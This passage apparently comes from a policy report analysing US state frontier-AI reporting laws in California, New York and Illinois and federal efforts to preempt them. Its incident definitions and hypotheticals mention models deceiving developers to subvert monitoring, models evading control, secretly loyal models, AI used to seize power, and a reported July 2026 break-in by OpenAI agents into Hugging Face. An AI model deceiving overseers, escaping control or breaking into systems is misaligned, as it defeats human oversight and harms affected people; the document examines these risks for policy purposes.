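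A state could have challenged the ban itself under the anti-commandeering rule, because it addressed only states and gave AI companies no instructions. The law firm DLA Piper noted arguments that Congress lacked the power to impose it. The ban's reference to interstate commerce would have helped the federal government argue that it gave companies a right, as *Murphy* requires. The state's case looks stronger for rules on how its own agencies bought and used commercial AI, which Cantwell warned the ban would stop states from enforcing. Blocking those rules comes closer to managing a state government than to freeing a private company from regulation.

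### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

In the Senate, the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that is extraneous to the budget. The House text was unlikely to survive such an objection because a plain ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. The presiding officer rules on objections on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure. Waiving the rule takes sixty votes, and the Republicans had 53 seats.

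Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on a grant. The committee's June 5 text attached the condition to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the new money at $500 million. A state that accepted the condition would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

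Senators disagreed about how much a state would lose by refusing. Congress had given BEAD about $42 billion in 2021, and opponents feared that the condition might apply to that money too. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised in June that the reworked moratorium could stay in the bill. She later asked Cruz to rewrite it again to make clear that the condition applied only to the new $500 million.

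The amount mattered for a state that wanted to keep a reporting law. Divided equally among fifty states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a state with California's budget could easily do without, while the whole program comes to about $850 million each. Poorer rural states needed the grants most and were less likely to have a frontier developer to regulate. Under the narrow version, the few states with a strong interest in AI reporting could therefore probably have afforded to refuse the money, an option the House version did not give them.

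### The failed compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most important Republican holdout. National Law Review quotes her as saying that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive federal law. But on the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version. According to Inside Privacy, it would have cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. These included laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, if they did not burden AI too heavily. The listed exemptions did not include laws on catastrophic risk.

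The deal lasted until Monday, June 30. That evening, Blackburn said in a statement to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that she appreciated Cruz's efforts but that the provision could let large technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins of Maine and Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts in an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

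The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, during an all-night session of votes on the budget bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Trump signed the rest of the bill into law on July 4.

Even Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it. After Blackburn left the deal, the provision's supporters probably could not win, and voting to keep it would have given future opponents something to use against them. So the near-unanimous vote is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz had to offer Blackburn major concessions only days earlier, when he could lose few Republican votes and still win, and that better reflects how divided senators were.

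### Who opposed the moratorium, and why

State officials made up much of the opposition. A bipartisan group of attorneys general objected, as did lawmakers of both parties from all fifty states. According to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, they were concerned about losing the ability to deal with local AI problems. The ban would also have removed laws that the attorneys general enforced.

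Republican officials had another reason to oppose the moratorium, since many of them believe in limiting federal power whichever party holds it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the collapse of Republican support in Congress to Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative members. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led seventeen Republican governors in a letter asking congressional leaders to drop the moratorium and leave states free to protect their residents.

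Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media argued that the moratorium would block state protections against harmful chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Even with the exception the House added for criminal laws, by Cantwell's account, a state could have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexual deepfake, but the victim could no longer have sued under a state AI law.

Musicians and actors had a similar interest. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 expanded protection against the unauthorized use of a person's voice to cover AI imitations. Cantwell listed it among the laws the ban might preempt, because it specifically mentions AI. This was also a local economic issue for a senator from Tennessee, where Nashville's music industry is a major employer.

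The leading supporters were in the White House and the technology industry. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) names the presidential advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, and describes the measure as the top priority of companies that included Microsoft and Meta. Companies wanted to avoid differing state requirements and the costs of meeting them. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, gave a constitutional reason, calling it "extraordinarily important" that the federal government set the rules for interstate commerce (Jackson, *‘Big Beautiful’ Bill Blocking US State-Based AI Regulations Passes House*, 2025).

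The two sides also counted the affected laws differently. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the ban, found at least 200 automation-related laws that the ban would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Reason, a libertarian magazine, wrote that nearly 100 state AI laws would remain in force after the vote and that nearly 1,000 more were pending. The counts depend on what qualifies as an AI law, since Public Citizen's included rules for self-driving cars. By either count, very few of the laws at stake concerned frontier models.

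### Did the Senate vote to protect oversight of frontier AI?

The 99 to 1 vote shows that Congress wanted states to remain free to pass AI laws in general, and supporters of state reporting laws can cite it. But the leading senators' public arguments were mostly about dangers other than those that reporting laws address.

Cantwell's summary is useful evidence because she wrote it to show colleagues what they would lose. It covers discrimination by algorithms, sexual deepfakes, political advertising, privacy, government purchasing and imitations of performers. The examples closest to frontier reporting are two California laws, one on disclosing training data and one on identifying AI-generated content, but neither requires developers to tell officials about dangerous capabilities. After the vote, Cantwell again spoke of consumer protection and mentioned robocalls and deepfakes, according to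 Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025).

Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to the moratorium because they valued their own states' existing AI regulations and did not want to risk popular internet grants. A senator with either concern could support a later bill that spared those regulations and left the grants alone, even if it ended state reporting requirements for frontier models.

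Blackburn's position shows how this might happen. Her June 30 statement named two kinds of legislation that Congress should pass before it blocked the states, the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework, neither of which is about catastrophic risk. She wanted federal protection before preemption and did not claim that states should always have final authority. The failed compromise had already tested this approach by exempting laws on children and artists while offering nothing to states that wanted safety reports from frontier developers. Blackburn briefly accepted it, and her withdrawal does not show whether she would have accepted stronger wording on the subjects she cared about.

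Some opponents did raise the dangers of advanced AI. Greene objected to restricting states for a decade when nobody knew what AI would be able to do by then. Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing so fast. He wanted a national standard that would require developers to publish how they test for severe risks. His argument supports disclosure more clearly than it supports state regulation, since a good federal law could require the same disclosure.

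The moratorium threatened child-safety laws, musicians' rights, consumer lawsuits and state purchasing rules, which helped to unite a broad coalition of groups against it. Its defeat preserved state authority over frontier developers along with the rest. A narrower bill aimed at frontier developers would threaten fewer of these groups, and it would be easier to defend as a national rule if it included a federal reporting duty. State reporting laws therefore have less political protection than the margin of the vote suggests.

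In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment thought the loss of Republican support could deter Congress from trying again soon. Without another reconciliation bill, supporters of preemption would need a bipartisan compromise, which Carnegie considered especially unlikely. But by November 17, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws*.

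## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

Senate Bill 1047, California's first major attempt to regulate frontier developers, would have given the state power over AI models as well as information about them. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut down a covered model, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

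Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Six weeks earlier, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives had urged him to do so in a letter, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". They had no legal power over a state bill. Newsom said the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. Whether or not the letter influenced him, members of Congress who dislike a state AI law can lobby a governor of their own party instead of seeking preemption. Biden's order still required the largest developers to report to Washington, so the veto did not leave government uninformed.

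### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), exactly one year after the veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026. It too covers only the largest models, but it lets developers decide whether to release them and requires developers to disclose how they decide. The 10^26 threshold includes later fine-tuning, so a company can become a frontier developer by adding enough training to an older model.

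Large frontier developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, protect model weights and review a model's dangers before releasing it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

The duty to report incidents applies to frontier developers of any size. They must tell Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, about four kinds of critical safety incident:

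- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

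Only deception by the model can trigger a report before any harm occurs. The exception for tests makes it hard to classify an incident that starts in a test and spreads beyond it, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The developer in the pathogen example would probably have no incident to report. Its tests revealed a dangerous ability and weak safeguards, but nobody had stolen the model or suffered an injury, and the model had deceived no one. The developer would have to summarize the finding publicly when it released the model, though it could redact details to protect public safety or national security. By then, an emergency office would have lost most of the benefit of an early warning.

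A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within fifteen days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, which could include the FBI. A federal agency might therefore learn of the most urgent dangers two weeks before Cal OES does.

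Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. A company may run its most capable systems in-house for months before selling them, or never sell them, and outsiders would otherwise learn little about this use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office of another "reasonable schedule". The duty covers only assessments that the developer has made. A developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal use, so it cannot easily stop making assessments, but it has considerable freedom to decide how thorough they are.

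Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. They may also pass on reports from employees, but this power does not expressly cover the summaries on internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. All three kinds of document are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and governor an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information on incidents.

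SB 53 also lets some employees inform officials when their company does not. They may report evidence of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the act, to the attorney general or a federal authority. A developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the complaint.

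These protections cover only "covered employees", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and finds signs of a secret loyalty may not qualify, because safety is not her job. California's general whistleblower statute would still protect her if she reported a suspected violation of law. But a secret loyalty does not in itself violate SB 53, so she would have to report a suspected violation of some other kind, such as a false public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

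Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident as required would owe no fine under the act. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of that revenue, and an alarming report could easily cost it more in lost business.

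### New York's RAISE Act, before and after the amendment

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes that lawmakers would pass later. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

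The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June, resembled SB 1047. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general seek an injunction to enforce the ban. The amendment removed the ban and the reference to injunctions, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

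Hochul's changes also narrowed what developers must report. In the 2025 text, a "safety incident" could be the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorized use of a model, autonomous behavior that no user had requested, or "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". Any of these counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. In the pathogen example, the developer's controls had clearly failed. The final version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead uses California's four kinds of incident word for word.

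The 2025 text also named the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division as recipients. Either could have asked to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The final act includes none of these provisions. An earlier print of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* had a section on employees' rights, but lawmakers dropped it before they passed the bill, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

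The amendment strengthened the law in some respects. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It added quarterly summaries on internal use, and a developer that wants a different schedule needs the state's agreement. California does not require that agreement. The amendment also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that was slow to recognize an obvious incident could more easily claim that the period had not yet begun.

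New York sends the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers fund the office through compulsory charges, so the federal government cannot threaten its budget by withholding grants. Madison was concerned about who controls an official's pay, and this office meets that concern better than an emergency office that depends partly on federal money. The office can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements, and may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities".

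A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. A privately held company must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. If a federal official or a relative had a large stake in a private developer, a state regulator would have the name without a leak or a subpoena. But the threshold for publicly traded companies is 50 percent, so many would have no one to list. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for not correcting false information, but that adds up to only $365,000 a year, too little to deter a large developer with something to hide.

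### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Pritzker, a Democrat, said many people in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. The accusation is partisan, but Madison's theory depends on state officials having a political motive to challenge the federal government.

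The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report incidents to both the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and the attorney general. They must do so within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois elects its attorney general separately from its governor, so a governor who sided with a developer could not silence both offices by giving orders to the agency. Most duties start in January 2027, but large developers have another year to put a framework in place and hire an auditor.

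From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, public reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published and other material it reasonably needs. In its report, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material deviation from the requirements.

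The mandatory audit gives Illinois an account of the developer's conduct that the developer did not write, which California and New York lack. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but to hide a test result it would have to deceive a specialist with access to its files. However, officials receive only a redacted copy of the audit, and it does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the act.

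The engrossed version of the Illinois bill also protects covered employees who go to the emergency agency, while California's list of protected recipients leaves out Cal OES. The Illinois bill has the same maximum fines as New York's law and similar disclosure rules, except that developers must renew their statements every year.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813, which Newsom approved on September 9 according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a framework for the state to designate "independent verification organizations". ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes these as outside bodies qualified to assess AI models, their risks and their safeguards. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according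 to CIO Dive, a technology trade publication.

Both laws concern the supply and quality of auditors, and neither appears to create another recipient for incident reports. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not specify what those parties must do. A pool of qualified assessors could make that description more meaningful and might help developers meet the Illinois requirement in 2028. The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, said in a press release that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

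The table lists the main documents that developers must send to state offices. All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, which lets the developer choose an appropriate authority. "Emergency agency" means the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

| Document | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Cal OES | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
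| California internal-use summary | Cal OES | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or a schedule the developer sets | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
| New York incident report | DFS office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
| New York internal-use summary | DFS office | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or a schedule the office accepts | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
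| New York ownership disclosure | DFS office | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Beforehand, then every 2 years or after a material change | DFS office | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois incident report | Emergency agency and attorney general | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois internal-use summary | Emergency agency | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or a schedule the agency accepts | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
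| Illinois ownership disclosure | Emergency agency | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Beforehand, then every year or after a material change | Emergency agency | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois audit report (redacted) | Emergency agency and attorney general | Annual independent audit | 30 days after the developer receives it | Attorney general | January 1, 2028 |

### Why a seizure of power may not count as a catastrophe

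The three states share one definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
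- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Suppose a president replaced reluctant soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him, and used them to cancel an election without killing anyone or damaging property. The risk would fall below the thresholds. Even if hundreds of people died, the systems would probably not meet any of the three conditions. A model that obeys its user has not evaded his control, and a cyberattack that a general supervises has human oversight. The definition covers AI that acts on its own and AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, but it largely leaves out AI that follows a human's orders to seize power.

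A model with a secret loyalty, which an army believes it controls but which serves someone else, is a closer case because it is arguably evading its user's control. The definition might apply if the model's makers foresaw that it could cause mass casualties. But the incident category for deception requires the model to deceive its developer, and if the company's own leaders had built in the loyalty, the model would be deceiving everyone else instead.

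Legislators had good reasons to be specific. Engineers can test whether a model gives expert help with a nerve agent, but assessing the risk that someone will misuse political power requires contested judgments about politicians. A broad category might let state officials demand reports about a campaign's ordinary use of AI, and people planning a coup would be unlikely to report it. Adding the seizure of power to the definition of catastrophic risk would mainly help employees, because the whistleblower rules use the same concept. Under the current wording, a safety researcher who discovered such a plan would have to link it to mass casualties, heavy property damage or another violation to be sure the act protected her.

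The laws could still reveal useful information indirectly. If a developer kept an exceptional cyberattack system for its own use and assessed the risk of the system acting without supervision, it might have to describe the danger in its quarterly summaries. An official who noticed could then ask why the company had not released the system, but these laws would not require the company to answer.

### Lawful activity of the federal government

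All three definitions exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". New York's 2025 text lacked this exception, which the state added when it copied California's definition.

The exclusion has a sound constitutional and practical basis. Under the Supremacy Clause, states may not regulate the federal government's operations. Military weapons can be designed to kill more than fifty people, so without an exclusion, a developer that sold a model to the armed forces might have to treat ordinary military use as a catastrophic risk. A state emergency office would then receive summaries of war plans that it had no authority to change and might not be able to protect.

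The acts neither define "lawful" nor say who decides what is lawful, so in practice the developer decides first. If Justice Department lawyers advised that a secret program was legal, a developer could leave it out of its risk summaries and say that it had relied on the advice in good faith. A state attorney general could ask a court to rule otherwise, but only if someone had already told her about the program.

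The exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and two of the four kinds of critical safety incident are defined without that term. If a military contractor's model went out of control during a lawful exercise and killed a soldier, the text would still require the developer to report the loss of control. It would also require a report if stolen model weights led to an injury. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity, so it would not cover a coup, even if the organizers claimed to be acting lawfully. The state would still have to show that the coup met the rest of the definition of catastrophic risk.

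California's act has another exception that might be easier for an executive to exploit. The act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If the Defense Department hired a developer to test a model and the contract barred it from sharing its findings outside the project, the developer could argue that it no longer had to report an incident from those tests to Cal OES. The word "strictly" should prevent developers from relying on vague confidentiality terms, but an executive and a developer who both wanted secrecy could write precise terms without Congress, and the contract itself might be secret. New York's act has no such clause.

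### When a federal report replaces a state one

The states also offered developers a way to avoid duplicate incident reports. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to use the federal standard complies with California's incident-reporting section as long as it meets that standard. Under the act, the federal rule "does not need to require critical safety incident reporting to the State of California."

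In that case, Cal OES would stop receiving the developer's incident reports. Failure to meet the federal standard would still violate California law, so the state attorney general could sue a developer that did not report to the federal government. But the attorney general might never learn of the violation, because the report would have been due at a federal agency, and a federal executive branch that sided with the developer would have little reason to tell the state it was missing.

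The equivalence test also depends largely on the text of the federal rule. The published requirements would remain as strict even if the agency quietly stopped reading the reports. Cal OES must withdraw the designation when a rule no longer meets the conditions, but it is unclear whether the agency's failure to enforce the rule would require withdrawal.

California keeps some protection because Cal OES "may" designate a federal rule, so a federal agency cannot force the state to accept its guidance. Even if Cal OES accepts the guidance, the quarterly summaries on internal use remain due. The clause would be most dangerous under a governor who shared the president's wish to help the industry and wanted to do it quietly.

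The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires developers that use a federal standard to send the DFS office copies of their federal incident reports when they send the originals. This gives the state the information without requiring developers to write a separate report. If federal officials classified a report, however, the developer might not be legally able to share it with New York.

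In Illinois, the clause is harder to trigger but has wider effects. A federal rule qualifies only if it also requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's. But the emergency agency "shall" designate a rule that meets the conditions, so it appears to have less discretion than Cal OES. A developer that follows the designated rule complies with the whole Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. It could then stop sending incident reports, and perhaps internal-use summaries, to the state, with no duty to send copies.

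These clauses had no practical effect when New York completed its law. The law firm Davis Polk noted after Hochul signed the amendment that no federal incident-reporting standard existed. If Congress or a federal agency created one that all three states accepted, a developer could lawfully send its incident reports to the federal government and, of the three states, send a copy only to New York.

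The case for the clauses is reasonable. A national system might detect patterns that separate state offices would miss, and developers would spend less time on paperwork during an emergency. Accepting an equivalent federal rule also makes it harder to argue that state law obstructs federal policy. New York's version keeps nearly all these benefits and adds only the work of sending an email.

### Three offices with the same definitions

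State legislators deliberately borrowed from one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws share a core template and that a common state model is emerging. A gap in the shared wording is therefore a gap in all three laws. For example, the pathogen test result falls outside the incident definition in all three states.

Developers are likely to reuse their paperwork across states. Davis Polk advises them to adapt their California procedures for New York's act. This is sensible legal advice, but it makes both states more likely to receive reports with the same mistakes.

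Supporters of common definitions can reply that they make the state system cheaper to comply with and harder to attack. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the alignment may ease compliance for companies operating in several states. That weakens the claim that state laws are an unworkable patchwork, and so weakens the case for preemption. California and Illinois themselves accepted the argument for uniformity when they barred their cities from regulating frontier developers separately.

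Common terms should also help states work together. If a developer told New York that a model had deceived its safety team but told California that nothing reportable had happened, officials comparing the two accounts would not have to wonder whether the states' definitions differed. Attorneys general could build similar cases from the same facts, and one state court's interpretation of the terms would be useful in the other states.

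However, the sharing rules do not fully support such cooperation. New York may send reports to other "governmental entities", which is broad enough to include another state's attorney general. California and Illinois name the federal government and their own officials but do not mention other states. Neither expressly forbids sharing with other states, but a cautious lawyer at Cal OES could more easily justify sending a report to the federal government than to New York. When the White House sides with the developer, sharing with another state should be the easier of the two.

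The reporting channels are more independent in other respects. A financial regulator reads the reports in New York, while emergency officials read them in California and Illinois. New York and Illinois collect information on who owns private developers, Illinois will have auditors, and California and Illinois protect safety staff who report concerns. These differences could reveal a false or missing report, but they do not expand the kinds of danger that must be reported.

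The laws leave some room to widen what developers must report. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it is not assigned to review the definition of an incident. New York's office can recommend changes to the whole act and can consider new reporting requirements by rule. For example, it could ask developers to report failed safeguards before release, as the 2025 bill would probably have done, and still accept the same incident report as California.

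## Federal executive action against state AI laws since December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It opened a White House campaign against state AI laws like the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on December 19. Attempts to block such laws through Congress had failed twice that year, so Trump turned to the executive branch. The order gave tasks to the Justice and Commerce Departments, two regulatory commissions and his own advisers. Each had to rely on legal authority from existing statutes.

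### The AI Litigation Task Force

In Section 3, Trump gave Attorney General Pam Bondi thirty days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of minimal regulation. Bondi created it on January 9, 2026, in an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Its members come from several parts of the department, including the Solicitor General's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. Bondi listed three grounds for suing a state: its law is illegal, it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or existing federal regulations override it.

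Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the officials who choose which state laws to challenge and the lawyers who challenge them all work in the executive branch. Creating the task force therefore changed no company's legal duties. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, went further, telling MS NOW in *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* that without action by Congress, the president had "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws. That goes too far if he meant that the department cannot sue at all. It can ask a court to strike down a state law that violates the Constitution or a federal statute, as it did in the Arizona registration case.

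The Justice Department set up a separate task force in November 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The department is therefore responsible for both policing AI misuse and challenging state AI rules.

### The Commerce Department's list and the broadband money

In Section 4, Trump told the Secretary of Commerce to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within ninety days, by March 11, 2026, and to identify laws for the task force to challenge. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. A state reporting law might fall into the second category. Courts don't have to follow the Commerce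 Department's opinion that a law is unconstitutional.

The department missed the deadline for the list and had still not released it when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote about the first federal court filing, made on April 24, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

Section 5 directed the Commerce Department to make states with listed laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for the BEAD broadband program's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. No state can lose money under this rule until the department names the onerous laws, but the uncertainty may deter legislatures from passing bills that could be listed.

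The legal basis for the penalty is doubtful. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but the Supreme Court requires it to state them clearly, and the 2021 statute that created BEAD has no condition about AI laws. The Senate voted to remove a similar condition from the budget bill five months before the order. Courts hesitate to infer much from proposals that Congress rejected, but the vote makes it harder to argue that Congress had already given the department the power to impose one.

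Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants and determine whether it could require states with conflicting AI laws to sign a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while receiving the money. Under such an agreement, a state's reporting law would not be repealed, but the state's attorney general would be unable to fine a developer that ignored it.

### The proposed federal reporting standard

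Section 6 of the order targets state reporting most directly. It required the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. His deadline was ninety days after the Commerce Department published its list, so the department's delay also postponed the FCC's proceeding deadline. Broadband Breakfast did not include an FCC standard among the main preemption attempts it listed in late November 2026.

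Unlike the order itself, a valid FCC regulation could preempt state law. But Congress created the FCC to regulate communications by wire and radio, and no statute expressly gives it authority over AI models. A developer's report about a failed safeguard has little to do with how a telephone or broadband company carries data. The FCC had already considered preempting state AI policy in a 2025 proceeding on wired networks, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). EPIC and several state attorneys general filed comments in that proceeding.

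An FCC standard could also divert reports from the states without preempting anything, if it were strict enough to satisfy their federal equivalence clauses.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

In Section 7, Trump told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement.

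The FTC argued that companies lead customers to expect that their models will try to answer accurately, so a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers for ideological reasons deceives them. On this view, a state law that requires the distortion conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The FTC named Colorado's AI Act as an example and claimed that federal law implicitly overrides such an act wherever the two conflict.

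A company could avoid the charge of deception by telling customers about a change that state law required, provided the disclosure was prominent enough. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy And Preemption Of State AI* notes that a line buried in the terms of service might not be prominent enough. The option to disclose weakens the preemption argument, because it lets a company obey both governments. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, concludes that the FTC made no meaningful case for preemption. In his reading, the proposal governs what companies claim about their models and leaves them free to build a politically slanted model if they disclose the slant.

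EPIC objected on July 31 that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state consumer law, and is more likely to deceive someone by breaking it. It also argued that the FTC was discouraging companies from following state law by threatening to sue those that did, and that preemption was a matter for Congress. The last point is right about a policy statement, which only announces how an agency intends to use its powers, but it would be weaker against a formal FTC regulation issued under authority from Congress. On the same day, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a joint comment with the attorneys general of the District of Columbia and nineteen other states, including California, New York and Illinois. The FTC's policy statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

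Even if the FTC adopts the statement, it should not affect reporting duties, because a company can report an incident to Cal OES without changing any answer its model gives to a customer.

### The exceptions

In Section 8 of the order, Trump asked two advisers to draft a national AI framework for Congress. They were not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), or on states' own purchase and use of AI. They could add other topics to this list of exceptions. The White House released the framework on March 20, 2026.

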